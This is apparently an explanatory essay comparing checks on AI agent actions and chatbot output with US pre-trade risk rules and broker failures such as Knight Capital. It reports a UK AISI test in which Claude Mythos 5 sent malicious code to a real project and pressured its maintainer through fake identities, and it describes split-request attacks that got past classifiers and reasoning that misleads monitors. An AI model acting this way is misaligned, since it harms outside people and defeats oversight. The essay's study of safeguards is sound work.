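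A workable rule is to run an action immediately if the user can undo it, it stays inside the user's system and the possible loss is small. If the action fails any of these tests, an automated checker should approve it first. A person should also approve it if the loss could be large and the action either reaches other people or can't be fully undone.

| Proposed action | Can the user undo it? | Does it reach others? | Possible loss | Treatment |
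|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | No | Small | Run at once |
| Delete a folder holding a day's work, with no backup | No | No | Moderate | Automated check |
| Email a lunch invitation | No | Yes | Small | Automated check |
| Email customer records to an outside address | No | Yes | Large | Automated check and a person |
| Delete rows from a live customer database | Partly | Yes | Large | Automated check and a person |

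The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Holding an action is worthwhile if

r × p × L > w + f × b

Here p is the chance the action is harmful, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of harmful actions the checker catches. The wait is w, the chance of a false block is f, and the burden of recovering from one is b.

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that destroys a day's work, or 28,800 seconds. With Anthropic's 17% miss rate, checking a deletion saves 0.83 × 0.001 × 28,800, or about 24 seconds on average. If the check takes 2 seconds, and each of the 0.4% of harmless actions that it blocks is delayed by a minute, it adds about 2.2 seconds on average, so it is well worth running. For an edit that the user could reverse in a minute, the check saves only 0.05 seconds, so it wastes more time than it saves.

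The formula works less well when an action affects other people, because the user saves the two seconds but somebody else may bear the loss. A provider should therefore hold outgoing actions even when the user would rather not wait. Anthropic does this for some data leaks, which its checker should never approve. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

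### Holding 10 actions out of 200

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to finish a task that would take 30 minutes without checks. The service holds 5% of them for 2 seconds each:

200 × 0.05 × 2 = 20 seconds

Holding all 200 actions would add 6 minutes and 40 seconds, making the task take 22% longer instead of 1%. If 7.2% of actions needed review, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the delay would be about 29 seconds.

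Holding every action also increases the number of false blocks. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of the actions it checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 4% in a task with 10 checks and 55% in a task with 200. An agent that can try another way will usually recover, but one that stops at the first block would fail to finish more than half of its harmless 200-check tasks.

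Holding every action for a check can catch harmful ones that the sorting rule misses. If the rule holds 5% of actions, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the checker catches 83% of the harmful actions it sees, the system stops about 75% of them. Checking all 200 actions would raise this to 83% but add 380 seconds per task. That delay is too long for an agent tidying a laptop but could be justified for one with access to a bank's systems. Neither percentage accounts for steps that are harmless individually but harmful together.

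A two-stage checker makes it faster to check every action. If a fast filter takes 0.2 seconds per action and sends 8.5% of actions to a 2-second review, checking 200 actions takes about 74 seconds. If a person takes 10 seconds to approve each action, approving 10 takes 100 seconds and approving all 200 takes more than half an hour. Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped noticing dangerous commands well before the end of a session that long.

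### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise without checking its agents' actions before they took effect. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

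In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. Faulty task instructions were part of the cause. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they told the model the intended route was off limits. But the institute says that agents behaved this way even in some runs with correct instructions.

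The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but the institute's security team did not notice unusual traffic until July 28, when it stopped every run within an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the agents in this and similar incidents at other organisations "weren't being monitored". The malicious code did no damage because the software project had its own check before release, which requires a maintainer to accept an outsider's change before it takes effect. This maintainer was also in a better position than Anthropic's testers, with a single suspicious change to a project they knew well.

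In October, the institute published its attempt to explain the conduct, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team replayed the run in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually recognised, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. Yet even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

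Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments were poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect. Anthropic had found a similar bias in September while investigating other incidents involving its models.

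In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The improvement in newer Claude models is also uncertain because they recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested.

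These results are strong evidence against letting an agent decide whether its own actions need approval. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer about the attack and still carry it out, so asking an agent to confirm that its plan is acceptable isn't reliable. A separate reviewer might do better, even if it is the same model, because it has no task to finish. The reviewer would still need good evidence, because before the edits Mythos 5 also often gave the wrong answer when asked.

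An agent's own explanation can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This supports Anthropic's decision not to show the agent's messages to Claude Code's checker, although reading the reasoning is still useful as a separate check.

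A rule that held any action reaching outside the exercise would have avoided the argument about whether the maintainer was real. Creating an account on a public website and sending code to a stranger's project both reach outside the exercise, so the system would have held them whatever Mythos 5 stated about the people involved. Nobody has rerun the exercise with such a rule, and the checker could still have approved the actions by mistake. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

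## Pre-trade risk checks: what the law requires and what they cost in speed

US stockbrokers once let clients' trading programs send orders to an exchange without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended this with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. Traders objected that the checks would slow them down, and some of the fastest did slow down or leave. But the main study of the change found that trading became cheaper for everyone else.

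### How clients came to trade without a check

US stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, which must be registered brokers or dealers. A hedge fund therefore trades through a broker, and each order carries the broker's identifying code. The broker is legally responsible for everything sent under that code.

A client's order usually passes through the broker's computers on its way to the exchange. The SEC's release adopting the rule (2010) describes a faster arrangement called sponsored access, in which the client sends orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifying code. Some brokers arranged for a filter along that route. Others had none, and traders called this "naked" access. A broker might then not know what a client was doing in its name or be able to stop it. Some brokers just relied on the client's assurance that it had its own controls.

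Clients used naked access mainly for speed. The research firm Aite estimated that a typical connection through a broker took 4 to 8 milliseconds, when some trading systems responded in less than one (WatersTechnology, *Aite*). Clients could also keep their strategies private and pay lower fees. Aite estimated that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares, although a broker that wrote to the SEC thought the figure could be as low as 10%.

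The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. Real errors had been smaller but still serious. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a firm trading through it went far over its credit limits.

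SEC chair Mary Schapiro compared naked access to giving your car keys to a friend with no licence and letting them drive alone, according to Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013). The SEC published its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, in January 2010, and nearly all of the 47 letters it received supported the aim. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, also supported it. Knight later became the best-known example of such controls failing. All five commissioners voted for the final rule, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*.

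### What Rule 15c3-5 demands

The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their clients'. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's software must reject it if any of these is true:

- The order would take the client or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital.
- Its price or size is outside the range the broker has set.
- It looks like an accidental duplicate.
- It breaks a rule that applies before entry, such as a halt in trading, or the client may not trade that security.

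The SEC requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves each broker to choose numerical limits that suit its clients.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It can buy the software from another company, but not from the client or a business tied to the client, because the client would then be "policing itself". Clients can add stricter limits. A broker can delegate some of the legal checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible if they fail. Several firms argued that the exchanges were better placed to run the checks. The SEC let brokers use tools supplied by an exchange, provided the brokers control the settings and have tested whether the tools work.

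The rule also includes a check after release. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after a trade goes through, from which they can see how much money is at risk and may be able to spot suspicious trading. They don't have to investigate possible fraud or manipulation right away. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

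### One order through the checks

A fund's program sends its broker a $40,000 order to buy 2,000 shares at $20, about the current market price. In this example, the broker rejects any order priced more than 5% from the market, any order above $100,000, and any order after the tenth identical one in a second. The fund's total limit is $1 million.

The software first confirms that the order comes from an authorised account, that the fund may trade this stock and that trading has not been halted. The order's price and size are within range. The price test would catch a typing error like the one the SEC describes, in which someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters 2 shares at $2,000. The order is only the third of its kind in the past second, so it passes the duplicate test. That test needs a looser setting for high-frequency traders, which may send many similar orders on purpose.

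The credit check depends on what else the fund has done. It has already bought $700,000 of shares and has another $275,000 in orders waiting at exchanges. Adding the new order gives

$700,000 + $275,000 + $40,000 = $1,015,000

The total is $15,000 over the limit, so the software rejects an order that passed every other test.

One large bank, Goldman Sachs, had suggested counting only completed trades. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before the results come back. But it accepted that some strategies cancel most of their orders, and that counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. A broker may therefore discount orders that are still waiting:

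exposure = completed trades + q × (waiting orders + new order)

Here q is the share of orders the broker expects to go through. If 20% of the fund's orders usually go through, its exposure is $700,000 + 0.2 × $315,000, or $763,000, and the new order passes. If the market moves suddenly and every order goes through, the fund will be over its limit. The SEC requires brokers that use such a model to keep checking its accuracy.

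Limiting the client's total exposure also protects against the faulty program in the SEC's example. Each of its orders is worth only $6,000 and has a normal price, so all 120,000 would pass the price and size tests. If the client started the day with no exposure and the broker counted each order at its full value, a $1 million limit would stop the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

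Keeping one total across several exchanges takes time, because the software must track every order on all of them. The SEC allows a simpler method that avoids consulting a central total. A broker can divide a $1 million limit among five exchanges, with $200,000 at each, and check each part separately. This is somewhat less accurate because the broker can't move an unused allowance from one exchange to another. A client that wants to buy $300,000 of shares on one exchange will be blocked even if it has bought nothing elsewhere.

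### How the SEC answered the objection about delay

Several firms told the SEC that the checks would slow orders, raise costs and reduce liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price). One letter warned that the strategies of some small trading firms would stop working. Another raised the concern that brokers would gain an advantage over their own clients. As the rule's last requirements took effect, *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quoted the head of one automated trading firm, who expected a "two-tier market" with fast brokers and slower customers.

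The SEC largely accepted the prediction. It expected longer delays, less liquidity and possibly fewer small brokers, but judged that preventing unchecked trading justified these effects. It also pointed out that the ban applied to every broker, so none could stay faster than the others by ignoring the risk. To avoid needless delay, it required only one layer of checks. When an exchange forwards an order to another exchange with a better price, the broker carrying it has to repeat only the price, size and duplicate tests.

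The SEC estimated that software and staff would cost $114 million initially, or about $83,000 for each of 1,375 brokers, and $113 million a year afterwards. Firms that gave their own figures put the technology alone at between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. Both estimates could be right, because the SEC assumed that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. The SEC gave no figure for the cost of lost speed or liquidity.

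### Europe and recent changes

The European Union's counterpart is part of MiFID II, a broad financial markets law that has applied since January 2018. Flanagan described the plan while it was still being drafted. Firms that give clients direct access must keep those clients within preset trading and credit thresholds and monitor their activity. As in the United States, direct access without such controls is illegal.

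The US rule, Rule 15c3-5, may soon need small changes because its exception for forwarded orders refers to Rule 611. Rule 611 requires brokers and exchanges to send an order to the venue with the best quoted price. The SEC proposed repealing it on June 11, 2026, according to The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules that would need conforming amendments, which update references to a repealed rule. In July 2025, the SEC asked for comments on extending Rule 15c3-5's existing record-keeping requirements, without new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

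### What happened when the checks slowed trading

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on the harm caused by delay. Most of the rule took effect on July 14, 2011, but brokers had until November 30 to introduce the aggregate credit and capital limits. The study examines the November deadline, so it measures the effect of adding these limits when the other checks were already compulsory.

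The team followed 120 US stocks, divided equally into large, medium and small companies, for 80 trading days from October 2011 to January 2012. This gave 9,600 stock-days, each covering one stock on one day. They estimated the effect with equations of this form:

outcome = the stock's usual level + time trend + β × (after November 30) + other factors

β is the change that remains after controlling for the trend and other factors, such as the stock's price and how much it moved that day. The table gives the main estimates from the study's *Internet Appendix*, with the changes in quotes and trades converted to percentages.

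| Measure | Change after November 30, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Share of trades hitting a new quote in the 200-microsecond bucket | −2.1 percentage points |
| Share of trades hitting a new quote after more than 900 microseconds | +2.5 percentage points |
| Number of quotes | about −24% |
| Number of trades | about −15% |
| Price impact, after 15 seconds | −0.007% of the share price |
| Effective spread (the trader's cost) | −0.004% of the share price |

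The first two rows show how quickly traders reacted to a new best price (a microsecond is a millionth of a second). The fastest reactions became less common and the slowest more common. The shift was larger for medium and small companies, where the 200-microsecond share fell by about 3 percentage points, than for large ones, where it fell by 0.7.

Trading fell, as the SEC had predicted, but it also became cheaper, and more shares were available at the best prices. The SEC had not predicted these improvements. The explanation involves market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell a stock and earn the small gap between their two prices.

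A market maker might be offering shares on Nasdaq at $20.01 when a burst of buying on another exchange pushes the price there to $20.05. The market maker wants to raise its offer, but a fast trader who saw the same burst tries to buy at $20.01 first. If the trader succeeds, the market maker has sold each share for 4 cents less than it is now worth. Economists call this adverse selection. A market maker that often loses this way has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

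After November 30, the fast trader's order had to pass a credit check first, so the market maker more often won the race to cancel its old offer. Cancelling the offer didn't increase the market maker's exposure, so a credit limit gave no reason to delay it. Some strategies that depended on winning these races left the market. The quote data fit this account. After a trade on another exchange, the share of Nasdaq quote changes that came within about 3 milliseconds rose by 1.1 percentage points, and the share that took more than 100 milliseconds fell by 0.8 points.

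Who received the benefit can be seen by splitting the trader's cost in two:

effective spread = price impact + realised spread

The effective spread is the trader's cost compared with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Price impact is how far the midpoint then moves in the trader's favour, which is the market maker's loss from adverse selection. The realised spread is what the market maker keeps. Measured one second after a trade, the effective spread in the sample averaged roughly 0.067%, made up of 0.028% price impact and 0.039% realised spread. After the change, price impact fell while the realised spread stayed about the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that competition made market makers pass the entire gain on to traders, who saved about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade, or 6% of the average cost.

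An earlier working paper reported a larger fall of 9.6%, according to Themis Trading. It seems to be a first version of the same study, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### Could something else have lowered the costs?

Trading often changes around the end of the year, and a before-and-after comparison could mistake that change for the effect of the rule. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis around November 30, 2012, when no new requirement took effect, and found no significant change in price impact. When they combined the two years, price impact after 15 seconds fell by 0.006% of the share price more in 2011 than in 2012, close to the original estimate of 0.007%.

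The study also compared 80 small and medium US companies with 80 Canadian companies of similar size whose shares did not trade in the United States. Daily quotes fell by about 18,500 per stock in the US group and rose by about 3,400 in the Canadian group. Estimated trading costs fell by 0.0026 in the United States and by 0.0009 in Canada. Since the rule did not apply in Canada, the decline there suggests that about a third of the US decline would have happened anyway. The remaining two thirds still support the study's conclusion. This comparison is rougher than the main one because it leaves out large companies and estimates trading costs from daily data.

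Price impact did not fall in July, when the rule's earlier requirements took effect. The SEC had thought that most brokers already filtered orders in some way, so those requirements may have changed little in practice. A credit limit may also take longer to check than a price, because it depends on the client's other orders.

Zhu (2022) describes an exchange, IEX, that deliberately delays every incoming and outgoing message by 350 microseconds. The SEC approved it as a public exchange in 2016. Zhu notes that the design is still debated, but cites work by two of the naked-access study's four researchers as evidence that slowing the fastest traders can help.

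The study measured reaction times, trading activity and costs. It shows that a compulsory check did not damage the market, but not how many faulty orders the credit limits stopped or how much harm that prevented.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The trading rule is a good model for checking an agent that spends money. An agent with a $500 budget could send ten orders of $100 before any shop confirms a sale. If the checker counts only confirmed purchases, it will approve all ten, because its total is still $0. A checker that counts each order as it goes out, as the SEC requires, would stop the agent after five.

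The principle of separating the checker from the trader also applies to AI. The SEC would not let clients, however sophisticated, supply the software that checked their orders, and OpenAI's researchers made a similar argument for having a separate agent review actions that go beyond the sandbox.

The argument for a common rule may apply to AI companies too. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it anyway. A chatbot provider that holds its answers for checking can lose customers to one that streams them immediately. If every provider has to run the check, holding answers no longer puts a careful company at a disadvantage.

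### Where the comparison breaks

Checking a trade against most limits is arithmetic, so the software will do it correctly even if the broker chose a bad limit. Deciding whether a paragraph about poisons is dangerous takes judgement, and even good checkers such as SentGuard sometimes get it wrong.

Trading also raises questions of judgement, such as whether a series of orders is an attempt to manipulate a price, which depends on what the trader intended. The SEC requires brokers to look for manipulation, but lets them do so after the trade. The success of pre-trade limits is therefore poor evidence that a check on harmful text will work, because the law never required brokers to make that kind of judgement before a trade.

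AI companies have a stronger reason than trading firms to check before release, because exchanges can sometimes cancel mistaken trades, but an AI company can't take back information such as a lethal dose once someone has read it. Exchanges cancelled many trades after the Google error in 2008, and again in January 2010 when mistaken orders cut the price of Rambus, a technology company, by about 35%.

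SentGuard's average check takes 36 milliseconds, 180 times as long as 200 microseconds. A delay that long would ruin many high-speed trading strategies, but a person reading a chatbot's answer would not notice it. Delay is therefore a weaker objection to a fast text check than it was to Rule 15c3-5. This conclusion does not apply to a check that takes several seconds, and the trading study is no guide to delays of that length.

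Slowing traders who profited by acting before others could respond reduced trading costs. Delaying a chatbot's answers has no clear equivalent benefit. Two people asking about a murder trial are not racing each other, so delaying one person's answer doesn't help the other. The closest parallel is probably shopping agents competing for the same concert tickets, where a check that slowed the fastest agents could give other buyers a better chance.

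## Splitting: when each piece passes but the whole should not

A broker that limits each order to 10,000 shares will stop a single order for 900,000 but pass 100 orders for 9,000 each. Brokers can catch split orders by adding up a client's recent orders. Someone can likewise spread a harmful request to an AI over several messages, conversations or accounts, but a simple total is much less useful there.

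### How a running total works

The broker chooses a time window of W seconds and a limit of L shares. Its software then applies one rule to each new order:

block if (shares ordered in the last W seconds + new order) > L

Suppose the limit is 50,000 shares in any 60 seconds, and a faulty program sends a 9,000-share order every second. Five orders pass, for 45,000 shares. The sixth would bring the total to 54,000, so the software rejects it. After a minute, the earliest orders no longer count toward the limit, and the program can send five more. If nobody switches it off, it will still order 900,000 shares, but in about 20 minutes instead of less than two, which gives someone a chance to notice.

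If the program sends one order every 15 seconds instead, the window never contains more than four orders, or 36,000 shares, and all 100 orders pass within 25 minutes. A daily limit of 500,000 shares would stop the 56th order at either speed, but a client could avoid it by spreading the orders over two days.

A daily limit can't replace the one-minute limit, because it has to be high enough to allow a full day of ordinary trading. With only the daily limit, the faster program could order 495,000 shares in its first minute. A broker therefore needs a short window to catch bursts and a long one to catch slow accumulation.

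If the software resets the total at the start of each minute, a client can send five orders just before the reset and five just after, for 90,000 shares in a few seconds. A rolling window prevents this, but the software has to store the time and size of every order in the window.

### Why large investors split their orders

Splitting is not suspicious in itself. Big investors usually trade in small pieces because a large order uses up the shares on offer at the current price and pushes the price against the buyer. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes a case from September 2012 in which a customer wanted to spread an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco over the day. A trader at Merrill Lynch sent it all at once by mistake, and Tyco's price rose 4% in less than two seconds.

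In a separate case about how Merrill Lynch reported where it had traded, the SEC noted that the firm typically split orders from asset managers and public pension funds into smaller "child" orders. On one type of trading venue, these customers' child orders resulted in more than 15.8 million trades over five years, covering 5.4 billion shares, or about 340 shares per trade. A rule that treated many small orders as a sign of wrongdoing would block much of the pension industry's trading.

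Brokers even split orders openly to fit under a limit. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes a Citigroup client who in May 2018 wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the same price, so the whole transaction should have had little effect on the market. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit on a single order, and staff sent it again in two parts. Only the first part, for 2 million shares, arrived in time. The exchange had also rejected the matching sale, but nobody noticed until too late. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

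Here the whole order was harmless and one piece of it caused the loss. The same thing could happen when an agent moves files to a new disk. If a checker blocks the copying but allows the deletion of the originals, and the agent doesn't notice the block, the user loses the files.

### Two cases in which the pieces passed

In March 2020, a control at J.P. Morgan Securities paused a client's order for a person to review. When the order resumed, the program handling it still used market prices from before the pause. The program sent more than 80,000 orders in less than a minute, according to FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA*. The firm's limits on a single order, which ranged from 100,000 to almost 10 million shares, did not stop them. The trading venues cancelled all the orders unfilled because their prices were too far from the market.

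The firm had a test for repeated orders, but FINRA (2023), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that the test blocked orders only after more than 50,000 with the same stock, direction and size had gone out within two seconds. If the program sent its 80,000 orders evenly over a minute, about 2,700 went out every two seconds, so the threshold was nearly 19 times too high to catch them, even if they were identical. The firm also counted orders separately for each connection to a trading venue, so with ten connections it could have sent 500,000 identical orders in two seconds without triggering a block.

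Citigroup's larger failure came on May 2, 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and entered one worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the basket contained 349 stocks. They averaged about $1.3 billion each, below Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock. The London desk had no limit on the basket as a whole, although the New York desk had had one since 2013.

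Two automatic blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. Most of the rest went to a program that cuts orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. This splitting helped limit the damage, because Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later. Even so, the firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell just over 4%.

Citigroup later cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. This was sensible, but on its own it would still allow a basket of 349 stocks to reach $87 billion, 1,500 times what the trader intended. Only a limit on the basket's total value addresses the mistake directly.

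### How the SEC's rule deals with splitting

Rule 15c3-5 requires US brokers to check the size of orders both individually and "over a short period of time", and to cap each client's total exposure. Where appropriate, brokers must also set narrower limits, such as for one stock or one industry. The SEC suggests early warnings when a client nears a limit, which would give the broker time to ask whether a series of small orders is deliberate.

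A total is only useful if it includes everything the client sends. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) therefore tells brokers that use several separate control systems to coordinate them. Some still don't, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*.

### When a total works for AI, and when it doesn't

These methods also work well for actions that a program can count. Suppose someone runs five shopping agents at once and gives each a limit of $500. Together they can spend $2,500, which may be far more than the person intended. The provider can keep one shared total, or give each agent $100. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes brokers using both approaches.

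Harm in text doesn't add up in the same way. Suppose a checker gives every message a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a harmful project consists of ten messages that each score 0.02, for a total of 0.2. An ordinary user who sends 100 messages with the same score reaches a total of 2. Any limit low enough to catch the project would also block the ordinary user, because the total mostly measures how much someone uses the service. The checker therefore has to store the content of the messages and compare them to see whether they fit together.

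### Within one answer

When a release buffer divides an answer into chunks, the checker has to check each chunk together with the user's question and all the earlier chunks. Attackers got past Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, which read the question and the answer separately, by spreading out harmful material so that no part looked alarming on its own.

The exchange classifier that replaced the pair handles split requests better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that a split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer, because it has to combine the parts to respond. Serious breaches, which the paper calls high-risk vulnerabilities, fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts.

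The rate fell by about half, but the two systems had only 15 breaches between them. If they were equally weak, the new one would have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time, given how many attempts each faced. The classifiers also protected different Claude models, though Anthropic doubts that this mattered much. The later systems that also read both sides did at least as well, so luck is a less likely explanation.

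The new classifier also took longer to defeat. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack did this against the new classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Scattering a request can also make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks of this general kind, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker may therefore get instructions that don't work, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a version that harms the answers less.

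### Across the turns of one conversation

To follow a conversation, the checker needs the user's earlier messages and the model's replies. For an agent, it also needs the actions so far. The application usually resends this text anyway, so most of the extra work is processing it again.

A checker can avoid rereading earlier text if it carries a compact memory forward, as Alfano and colleagues' probe does. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe reduced the amount of text the system could produce by only 0.6%. That figure excludes the extra graphics processor that ran the probe, but it suggests that a checker can keep a memory within a conversation without slowing the system much.

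*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) offers a way to measure how much such memory helps. It compares checkers that see only the current message with others that follow the conversation in sequence, and it records whether each alarm comes too early, on time or too late. Timing matters for a release check because an early alarm may stop a conversation that is still harmless, while a late one comes after the user has received the important piece. The test conversations are synthetic, and instances of one model, Gemma 4, wrote most of the material, so the team checked whether effects from earlier studies also appeared in its data.

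### Across separate conversations

A checker that reads only the current conversation can't connect today's question with one the same person asked last week in another conversation. To connect them, the provider has to keep the text of the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, and link it to the person's account.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a checker that looks for clusters of related requests across many independent conversations, and found that attackers who split a task could still often get past it. One difficulty is that people have good reasons to return to a subject. A student may ask about toxicology every week for a term, and a security engineer may spend months asking about the same kind of software flaw.

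The provider also has to decide how long the checker keeps its records, which raises the same problem as the broker's time window. If the checker deletes them after 30 days, it may never have all the pieces of a three-month project at once. Keeping them for a year would let it connect more of the pieces, but it would also find more coincidences.

### Across accounts and models

Someone who uses several accounts can keep each account's history looking ordinary. To catch this, the checker needs a record of recent requests from all users and any signs that particular accounts belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies this problem for a provider whose agents serve tens of thousands of people. An attacker can open as many accounts as they like and give each one a part of a cyberattack that looks harmless alone. A standard checker evaluates each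 request using only that request's context, so it cannot connect the parts.

The paper reports that a monitor with memory across requests can catch such attacks. This is more encouraging than the 2025 result but doesn't contradict it, since the newer work concerns agents carrying out cyberattacks, while the older work used questions about biology and cybersecurity. An agent's actions may give a monitor more to connect than a handful of questions do.

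A provider's memory does not cover models run by other companies or open models that people run on their own computers. The 2025 benchmark allows for this by letting its simulated attacker also use weaker models. Providers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, but they would have to exchange information about their customers with competitors.

Stock markets have a similar gap, since a client with two brokers can have two separate credit limits. The gap matters less there because each broker's limit still protects that broker from the client's losses, whereas pieces of dangerous knowledge can be combined wherever they came from. But an attacker would need a strong model only for the difficult pieces that weaker models can't supply, so the strong model's provider can still do some good by concentrating on those.

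### What a longer memory costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost. Suppose a million users each have ten conversations a day, of 5,000 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, the provider would need 200 gigabytes a day, or 6 terabytes for 30 days, which fits on a single large hard drive.

In a month, one user would have 300 conversations totaling 1.5 million tokens, and no checker could reread them all before releasing each sentence. Summarizing each conversation in 100 tokens would cut the total to 30,000, but a summary might omit a detail that becomes important later.

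The provider can instead make the comparisons in the background and give each account a risk rating. The release checker then only has to look up the rating, which takes almost no time. But if the provider updates the ratings once an hour, someone using many accounts at once could collect all the pieces before any rating changes. More frequent updates leave less time to do this but require more computing power.

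Comparing accounts can also produce many false links. Among 20,000 accounts there are about 200 million possible pairs, so a checker that wrongly linked only one pair in a million would produce about 200 false links. An attacker with ten accounts would produce at most 45 true ones. Real systems may look for larger clusters instead of comparing every pair, but they face the same problem, because most people who ask related questions are unconnected. Thirty students with the same chemistry assignment could easily look like one person with 30 accounts.

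A link between accounts is therefore weak grounds for blocking anyone. It is better used to decide which requests a slower, more careful checker should read. The students would then get their answers a little later.

The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. When the SEC proposed its rule, some firms worried that brokers would receive detailed information on their clients' trades. The SEC replied that only appropriate surveillance staff needed to receive the reports, and that it expected brokers to keep them confidential. An AI provider should restrict access at least as strictly, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, while a broker needs little more than prices and quantities to calculate a total. Keeping those conversations for safety checks also exposes them to thieves, curious employees and court orders.

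A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping records only of conversations that a first checker flags as relevant to a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. If it flagged 1% of conversations, the store in the example would shrink from 6 terabytes to 60 gigabytes. But the system would miss any project whose pieces all looked unrelated to those dangers, including some that the longer memory was meant to catch.

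## How checks that exist still fail

Checks can also fail when nobody is trying to get around them. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market, had been fully in force for eight months. Knight had several such checks, but none stopped the trades.

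### The old code at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the accident to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges.

Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anything started Power Peg again, it would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was filled.

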